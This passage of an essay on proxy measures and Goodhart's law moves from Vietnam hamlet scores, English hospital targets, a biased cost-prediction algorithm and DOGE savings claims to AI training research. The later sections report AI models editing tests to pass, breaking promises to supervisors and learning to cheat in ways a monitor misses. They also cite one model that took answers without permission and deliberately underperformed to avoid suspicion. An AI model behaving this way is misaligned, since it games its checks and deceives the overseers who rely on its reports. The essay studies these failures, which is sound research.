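3. They presume that what they can't easily measure isn't important. This is blindness.
4. They say that it doesn't exist. This is suicide.

Yankelovich's own example came from Ford. According to Jono, in *The McNamara Fallacy*, Yankelovich had given the company both statistics about small cars and research on what the cars meant to people. Ford kept the statistics and discarded the research, although the research mattered more.

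Yankelovich is a little too critical of arbitrary numbers. A cannery that leaves injuries out of its accounts has in effect valued them at zero, which is also arbitrary and probably less accurate than a rough guess. A guess at least gives people a figure to dispute. The later steps he describes are more dangerous, because by then people have forgotten that they left anything out.

### What Goodhart and Campbell said

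In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed" on it for purposes of control. The Bank had found a fairly stable relation between interest rates and the amount of money people held, but it broke down in the early 1970s after the Bank began to rely on it. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) connects the remark with the failure of money-supply targets in the 1980s, but Goodhart made it before Britain had adopted such targets. Goodhart's law can hold even if nobody cheats, because it is enough for banks and their customers to change their habits when the rules change.

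The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it will face, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. For example, a police chief under orders to reduce burglary can record burglaries as lost property, which makes the figures inaccurate, or take officers off other crimes, which can make the policing worse.

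The popular wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997. It is stronger than either original, since Goodhart and Campbell both described tendencies. (Researchers who train AI systems on proxies meet the same tendency.)

Both laws are mainly about proxies that go wrong, which presupposes that people wanted something other than the proxy. But one of Campbell's examples was the American practice of counting enemy dead in Vietnam, which he said had created a new military goal of having bodies to count.

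### Body counts and hamlet scores in Vietnam

The United States wanted a stable non-communist state in South Vietnam that could survive without large American forces. Its commanders hoped to achieve this by reaching a "crossover point", where the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, lost people to death and defection faster than they could recruit them. Commanders used the body count as a proxy for progress towards this point, but it covered only losses, not how many people joined the Viet Cong because of the killing. The count was also inflated and mixed up civilians with fighters. In 1970 the US Army's general counsel saw "a certain inescapable logic" in the charge that emphasising the body count led troops to break the rules on whom they could attack.

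Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, list some of the other figures commanders favoured. The army looked at the amount of ammunition it used, and the air force at missions flown and tons of bombs dropped. These figures measure inputs, so a commander who treats shells fired as an achievement appears to do better the more shells his gunners waste.

According to an often-told story, in 1962 the Air Force general Edward Lansdale told McNamara that his list of measures left out the feelings of ordinary rural people. McNamara pencilled the item in, then erased it because he couldn't measure it. Villagers' feelings were harder to count than bombs, but they could be measured. From March 1970, Vietnamese interviewers surveyed people's attitudes in six randomly chosen hamlets per province each month.

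The most elaborate measure was the Hamlet Evaluation System, under which American advisers began grading hamlets from A (very secure) to E (very insecure) in 1967. From July 1969, after McNamara had left office, a computer calculated the grades from 169 questions about security, politics and the economy. It sorted most of the answers into 19 topics and gave the hamlet a score between 1 and 5 on each. It then rounded every score to a whole number and combined the rounded scores, two or three at a time, into a single grade.

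Because of the rounding, a small difference in scores could change a hamlet's final grade. If there were only two topics, a hamlet that scored 4.7 and 4.49 would get a 5 and a 4, and so a B. With 4.7 and 4.5 it would get two 5s and an A. Planners saw only the final grade, which was one of the things they considered when deciding where to bomb.

Dell and Querubin recovered the formula and the original answers, so they could compare hamlets that had just missed a grade with those that had just reached it. The two groups were alike beforehand, and the researchers found no sign that the grade directly affected anything else, such as where troops went. In the next quarter, the share of months with bombing or shelling near homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in the hamlets that had just missed the grade, compared with an average of 28 per cent. The gap did not appear after the 1969 trial, when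 the computer produced grades but nobody sent them to the planners.

They then used this difference to estimate what the bombing did. Going from no strikes to the average number had the following effects:

| Outcome | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| The village has a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27 points |
| The Viet Cong's political organisation is active | +25 points |
| The Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 points |
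| The local government collects taxes | −25 points |
| Children have access to a primary school | −16 points |

Bombing therefore made hamlets less secure, which lowered their next grade and made further bombing more likely.

The individual estimates are imprecise. The true figure for guerrilla squads could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to nearly 50 points. The results also apply only to places that planners bombed because of the grade, not to those where they had good intelligence about an important target. But military records and opinion surveys show effects in the same direction as the hamlet data, so the advisers' reporting is unlikely to explain the results.

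This did not require anyone to game the grades, and large changes in them went with real changes in security. The planners were wrong about what bombing would do. A low grade could show that a hamlet was insecure, but not that bombing would help. The planners could have tested this by comparing hamlets on either side of a threshold, as Dell and Querubin did decades later with the same data. The historian Gregory Daddis similarly blames too much reliance on summary statistics and too little thought about what they implied. This is a reason to analyse figures more carefully, and gives little support for doing without them.

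Officials also had some confusion about ends. Between 1970 and 1971 they changed the formula to give economic topics less weight, so a hamlet's grade could change when nothing in the hamlet had. They could not have learned from any survey of hamlets how much a working market should count towards "security". McGeorge Bundy, the National Security Adviser, had also told President Johnson that bombing would be worthwhile even if it failed, because it would help to answer the charge that the government hadn't done all it could. The tonnage of bombs dropped was quite a good measure for that end.

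### Waiting for treatment in England

English hospitals provide the best evidence that targets can work. In 2000 the government set a maximum wait of 18 months for planned hospital treatment, starting in March 2001 and falling in stages to six months by the end of 2005. It published ratings of every hospital, and managers of poorly rated hospitals could lose their jobs. The Labour Party had pledged shorter waits at the 1997 election, so politicians had chosen this end openly and voters had a chance to reject it.

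The official figures improved quickly. Bevan and Hood report that 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments in 2002, and 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting over a year for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no such regime, the shares waiting that long were 10, 16 and 22 per cent.

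But Bevan and Hood also collected many examples of gaming:

- In a third of ambulance trusts, staff had "corrected" response times to meet an eight-minute target for life-threatening calls. Some trusts' records had a suspicious spike at eight minutes.
- Some hospitals left patients queuing in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others moved trolleys into hallways and called them beds.
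- Nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, which affected nearly 6,000 patient records.
- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients had left the emergency department within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data.

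*Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compares England with Scotland to estimate the effect of England's waiting-time targets. The two countries shared a health policy until 1999, and Scotland then chose not to punish managers for long waits. If English waits fell relative to Scottish ones after 2000, the targets are a likely reason. The paper estimates that the targets cut the proportion of people on the list waiting over six months by about 20 per cent, and the proportion waiting a year or more by closer to 60 per cent.

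A second paper, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, used the records of patients who had been through the system and looked at short waits as well as long ones:

| Patient's place in the range of waits | Estimated effect of the targets |
|---|---|
| Shorter than 90% of waits | 1 day longer |
| Shorter than 75% of waits | 1 day longer |
| Longer than 75% of waits | 11 days shorter |
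| Longer than 90% of waits | 55 days shorter |

The average wait was 13 days shorter. Hospitals also admitted 11 per cent more planned patients than they otherwise would have, without sending them home sooner or admitting fewer emergencies. Propper and colleagues found that hospitals had suspended or removed some patients from the lists, but saw no sign in death rates that this had harmed anyone's health.

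These reductions are relative to Scotland, and on the paper's own estimates most of the 13 days comes from waits lengthening in Scotland rather than shortening in England. The result therefore depends on assuming that English waits would otherwise have lengthened too. That assumption is reasonable, because published figures for Wales and Northern Ireland also got worse. Differences in health spending and staffing don't explain the gap. The comparison tests targets backed by the threat of dismissal, so it isn't evidence of what milder targets would have done.

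A hospital could also shorten the official wait by counting from a later point. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues covering 2006 to 2009. Official waits fell drastically, but the total time patients spent waiting in specialist care did not, because those with short official waits had spent longer having tests and appointments before they joined the list. The study covers a later period than Propper's, so it doesn't contradict her results. It suggests that patients can't tell from the official wait how long treatment will take unless they know when the count begins.

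Some changes that look like distortions may have helped. The economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied the four-hour emergency target in a paper whose abstract appears in Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018). Doctors treated affected patients more intensively and admitted more of them to expensive wards. Waits fell by 19 minutes and deaths by 14 per cent. The hospitals would have looked less efficient than before if judged only by cost per patient.

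The English case is good evidence that a target can be effective when people agree on what they want and the proxy is close to it. Whether the targets were efficient depends on how much a shorter wait is worth. Most people would accept an extra day on the shortest waits in return for 55 days off the longest, so there was little conflict between those patients. The people who lost their sight waiting for a follow-up appointment had a much stronger complaint, and their loss did not appear in the hospital's waiting-time figures.

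### An algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses, and use software to identify them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent automatically became candidates for the extra help. Among patients at that cut-off score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

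The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. It did not use race, and nobody had gamed it. But care for Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care and so received less of it.

The researchers trained new versions of the program on the same data and changed only what it predicted. When it predicted total cost, 14 per cent of the patients in the top group were Black, compared with 27 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. In a separate simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in illness disappeared. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation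 used patients' actual illnesses, which a program making predictions doesn't have.

If the purpose was to help the sickest people, cost was a poor proxy. An insurer that wanted to know next year's bills would have good reason to predict cost, and one that wanted to reduce them might have predicted only avoidable costs, such as emergency admissions. The researchers also tried predicting avoidable costs, and the Black share fell between the other two figures. So calling the original program a mistake depends on holding the health systems to their stated purpose. A count of chronic illnesses is also a proxy, because it includes only illnesses a doctor has diagnosed. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore checked results such as blood pressure and blood sugar, and again found that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

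The manufacturer found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tested a score that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84 per cent. New York's regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth, in October 2019. A 2024 federal rule required hospitals and insurers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to find and reduce discrimination by such tools. The rule doesn't settle whether an extra nurse should go to the sickest patient or to the one whose hospital bills she could reduce most.

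### Counting savings in Washington

In January 2025 President Donald Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, with Elon Musk as its public face. It cancelled contracts, grants and leases across the US government and published a running total of savings, which had reached $214 billion by that October. Some entries were clearly wrong. In February it listed a cancelled contract at the immigration agency as worth $8 billion when it was worth $8 million.

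The main dispute was over DOGE's method of calculating savings, which used each contract's ceiling, the most an agency may spend under it. Suppose an agency cancels a contract with a $10 million ceiling after committing $3 million and paying $2 million of that. It gets back the $1 million it had committed but not yet paid. The other $7 million had not been committed, and the agency might never have spent it. In August 2025 the news organisation Politico examined $32.7 billion of claimed contract savings and could verify about $1.4 billion.

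Better accounts would settle much of this disagreement. But even a correct total could not show that the government had become more efficient, because it leaves out what the money was buying. If an education department cancels a $1 million study of reading lessons, it saves $1 million but loses the study, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the study would have been worth.

Some of DOGE's supporters wanted a smaller government for its own sake, and for them a cancelled contract was a success in itself. Others wanted the same services for less money, and they needed someone to count the services as well as the savings. Both groups could support a department of "efficiency" without noticing that they wanted different things.

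## Experiments: AI systems trained on proxy measures

Researchers who train AI systems can come much closer to a controlled experiment than economists could when studying waiting-time targets in England's hospitals. The economists could not observe the same hospitals with and without targets over the same period, so they had to use Scotland as a comparison. AI researchers write the measure as a formula or a program, so what it counts is clear. They can train one copy of a model on it briefly and another for a long time, then test both copies separately for what they originally wanted.

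### Picking the highest score

Suppose a developer gets an AI model to write many versions of a program and keeps the one that scores highest on some test. The score is a proxy for the version's true value. Call the true value *V* and the test's error *N*, so the score is *V* + *N*, and measure both from their averages. If they are independent and normally distributed, a version that scores *x* has an expected true value of

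$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+N=x]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_N^2}\,x$$

where the two variances, σ², say how widely the true values and the errors are spread. If the variances are equal, the expected true value is half the score. The table assumes that both variances are 1.

| Versions tested | Highest score | Expected true value of the version with that score | True value of the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
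| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The winning version's true value is always lower than its score, and the gap grows with the number of versions tested. But its true value keeps rising too, so the developer still gains by testing more versions.

This changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are rare, but far less rare than under a normal distribution. Suppose a version scores 10. It may have a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or be an average version with an error of 10. With normal errors, the first explanation is about 70 billion times as likely as the second. With errors from a Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed example, the second is about 70,000 times as likely as the first. Beyond a certain point, a higher score then indicates a bigger error, and the expected true value falls from about 0.2 at a score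 of 10 to about 0.02 at a score of 100.

A score in a software test can easily be almost all error. If the test measures how fast a program runs, a version that tampers with the clock can appear a million times faster than the rest.

### Leaving something out

If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, the developer ends up with a version about as good as one picked at random. The result can be worse if the proxy omits something people value that competes for the same resources as what the proxy measures.

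*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a case in which resources are limited and a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a machine's objective includes only some of them. As an invented example, suppose scheduling software divides 12 hours of an eye specialist's time into *a* hours for new patients and *b* hours for follow-up appointments. The benefit to patients is ln(*a*) + ln(*b*), but the software gets credit only for new patients.

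| Hours for new patients | Hours for follow-ups | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 11 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 11.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 11.99 | 0.01 | −2.1 |

The proxy improves on every line, while the benefit can fall without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give necessary and sufficient conditions for this to happen with every incomplete proxy. The example needs some such condition, because if the benefit were *a* + *b*, it would be 12 however the software divided the time. The harm here arises because each hour of follow-up matters more as fewer remain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better if the objective can refer to everything they care about, or if they can revise it over time.

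An objective can also go wrong by rewarding the means as well as the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that collects a large reward *M* whenever it reaches its goal, but then has to spend a long time in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct except that it also gives *M*/20 for every step the agent spends in a state that is useful only as a way to reach the goal. If *M* is 100 and each trip to the goal takes 1,000 steps, an agent that keeps making the trip averages about 0.1 per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state averages 5, so the policy with the best average never reaches the goal. Scoring methods by the money or energy they yield, on the grounds that these help with most ends, risks a similar result.

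### Training past the peak

In 2022 researchers at OpenAI measured how quickly a proxy becomes unreliable. Companies that train chatbots usually ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a *reward model* to predict the choice. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly on the reward model. Asking people at every stage whether they like the new answers would be very expensive.

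Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the people with a fixed "gold" reward model. They used its preferences to train other reward models as proxies, then optimised answers against each proxy and recorded the gold scores of the results. One method was to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The other was *reinforcement learning*, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely.

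Under both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, although the training was still pushing the proxy score up. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where *d* measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the proxy. Whatever α and β are, the curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. A developer who trained that far would have lost everything the training had gained. Independent normal errors would have produced a curve that kept rising, so the proxies' errors must have been of a worse kind.

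The gold model was itself a stand-in for people, so the experiment measured how badly one model imitated another and left out any difference between the gold model and what people want.

Some newer methods adjust the chatbot directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with these methods, using another AI model's verdicts as the gold standard. The earlier formula fitted their results, but a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiment found no clear law for how the amount of preference data affects the curve.

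### Models that pass by cheating

Developers have since come to rely more on rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Tests are still proxies, though much less obviously than guesses about people's preferences, because a model can pass them by editing the test file or finding a stored copy of the answer. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks to complete with tools and counted how often they took such shortcuts. The rates ranged from zero, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Opus 4.5 also completed 88.5 per cent of the tasks, more than GPT-4o (79.5 per cent), which cheated occasionally. So a model could do very well on these tasks without cheating.

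DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a version of its V3 model, and V3 cheated only 0.6 per cent of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls this comparison suggestive but draws no general conclusion from differences between models' cheating rates, which depend on factors such as whether a model could see the tests and what the researchers counted as cheating.

The arithmetic of selection gives a reason to expect an increase. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers edit the tests and always pass, while the other 90 per cent are honest and pass 40 per cent of the time. If each round of training multiplies an answer's probability in proportion to its pass rate, the share that edit the tests goes from 10 per cent to 22, then 41, 63 and 81. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calculates such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to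 study evolution:

$$T_{t+1}-T_t=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t,s)$$

Here *T* is the average level of some trait among the answers, *s* is the level in a particular answer, and ω is the factor by which a round of training multiplies that answer's probability. A trait therefore spreads if it is correlated with whatever earns reward, even if the trait itself earns none. In the paper's simulations, the rewards change in the same way across several settings but the trait changes differently, so a developer who watched only the score could not have told the settings apart.

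In December 2026 Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, set out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Training on a wide variety of tasks would probably favour strategies that work on all of them, such as working out what the grader checks and supplying it, over narrower ones, such as knowing how to edit one kind of test file.

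### Doing what the grader rewards

That tendency is hard to detect, because a model that aims for a high score from the grader and one that aims to do what its developers intended behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish them.

Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, a grader rewarded single quotation marks in code, while company leaders insisted on double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted the quotation marks. They call the model *reward-seeking* if each copy tends to use the style that the grader in its own documents rewards.

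Putting the information in the prompt would have been easier but less reliable. When Højmark and colleagues tried such prompts, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

They applied the method to four copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional European law. When the documents instead described a conflict between two of those three, the results changed much less between copies. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

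In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. This time the documents were about honesty. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Documents given to the model | Early copy | Late copy |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |

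A developer who tested the two copies only under the second condition would conclude that training had made the model more honest, since the rate fell from 24 per cent to 9. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small difference for the early copy and a large one for the late copy.

Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained until they cheated by rewriting tests. On one style choice, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points before the cheating to 86 after it in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to rewrite tests.

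The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers adjusted their method many times before it worked reliably, and the extra documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The checkpoints also lacked safety training, so the 87 per cent is weak evidence of how often a released product would break a promise. But cheating does occur in later models. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

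### Passing the tests and getting the code merged

Programming is a good field for comparing a measure with an end, because software projects already have people whose job is to judge the result. On an open-source project, a *maintainer* reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the shared code. Running tests is much easier than asking a maintainer, so developers of AI models have mostly used tests.

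For about two years the standard measure was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 Python projects. A model reads a description of each problem and writes a change to the code without seeing the tests, and it succeeds if all the tests pass. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped to create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one case the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would have failed.

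That percentage amounts to about 82 problems. If nobody could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent. A model could hardly improve further without knowing things the description left out. Every leading model OpenAI tested could recite details of some problems or their solutions, which the model must have seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. This could happen without any model cheating, because the benchmark was made from public code that developers also used as training data.

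OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80 per cent of all the tasks must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, so passing them is less impressive than it sounds.

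Cognition, which sells an AI programmer called Devin, tried to measure the maintainer's decision more directly. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing down what would make them accept or refuse a change. Some criteria are "blockers", and a change that fails any of them scores zero. A change earns weighted points for meeting the other criteria.

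One task was to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest the old way. The program's output was exactly what the task required, so a test that checked only the output would have passed the code. The code failed the maintainer's criteria because the maintainer also cared about how easy it would be to change later. If somebody changes where the function sends its warnings, the other lines will go to the wrong place.

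Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43 per cent more blockers. It also gives more weight to requirements that a good programmer would infer, such as fixing the same bug wherever it occurs.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |

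SWE-2 was third of eight models on the older version and sixth on the newer one.

FrontierCode is still a proxy. For most of its criteria, programs and other AI models apply written rules to the model's work, and no maintainer looks at it. In 80 per cent of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, so the standard is closer to what a careful maintainer ought to accept than to what maintainers accepted at the time. Someone who needs a demonstration quickly and will then discard the code might reasonably prefer a model that passes the tests and ignores the other criteria.

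### A proxy can fail only if there is an end

Each of these experiments needs an end to compare with the proxy, so they don't support the conclusion that efficiency is whatever somebody decides to measure. The 2022 experiment could show a peak only because it had a gold score as well as a proxy score. OpenAI's engineers could call a test faulty only because they already had an idea of what it means to fix a bug. If high proxy scores had been all that anyone wanted, the last and most damaging stretch of training would have been the most successful.

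The experiments distinguish the best method by a measure from the method people would want, which Ellul treated as the same thing. Reinforcement learning is about as close to his automatism as anything people have built, since nobody deliberates at each step. It may well find the best method by its measure, and there may be only one. In the example of the eye specialist, the best schedule by the software's measure is determinate, but it leaves no time for follow-up appointments.

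The developers made mistakes, and a correct measure would have led to the right method, but this makes the method depend on getting the end right first. The experiments also can't show whether the ends were good. Højmark and colleagues count a model as misbehaving when it sides with the grader against OpenAI's leaders, and in the second row of the honesty table it was the grader that rewarded honesty.

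### Better measures, and more of them

There is good evidence that faulty measures of AI performance can be fixed. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81 per cent less often than SWE-Bench Pro, though elsewhere in the same article the figure covers all misgrading, including the rejection of good solutions. The company behind FrontierCode did this analysis itself. It keeps the tasks secret so that models can't learn them in training, which also makes the benchmark harder for outsiders to check. *FrontierCode 1.1*, by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, rates the benchmark "Not enough info".

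Using several measures should help as well. If a developer averages *k* proxies whose errors are independent, each with the same variance as the true value, the expected true value is *k*/(*k* + 1) of the average score. That is half for one proxy, 80 per cent for four and 90 per cent for nine. But if half of each proxy's error variance comes from an error they all share, the fraction stays below two-thirds however many proxies the developer adds.

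In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with several proxy reward models instead of one, and gave low scores to answers that the proxies scored very differently or that any of them scored low. This nearly eliminated the fall in the gold score when they picked the highest-scoring of many answers, and reduced it when they used reinforcement learning. That same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that such groups of models reduce reward hacking but don't end it, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

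A developer can also correct a known fault, but this may not solve the problem. Chatbots often learn to write long answers because reward models and human judges tend to prefer them. Rafailov and colleagues tried correcting for length during training, but this did not stop the eventual decline and may have made it worse. Developers can also stop early or otherwise limit how hard a system optimises, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists among the established proposals. On the curve from 2022, stopping at the peak would keep all the gain, but a developer who has only the proxy score can't see where the peak is.

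Adding a second measure can backfire if the model's reward depends on it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) studies training with a monitor that looks for cheating but makes systematic errors. When developers subtracted points for whatever the monitor flagged, models learned to cheat in ways it missed. Cloud instead lets the flagged examples change only a set of extra parameters, which the developer deletes after training. Because the monitor never affects the reward, the model gains nothing by fooling it. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, this reduced or stopped the cheating and kept most of the skill the models had gained at the intended tasks. The researchers could confirm this because they could tell another way which answers were honest. On work too difficult for anyone to check, a developer would have to trust that the method still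 works.
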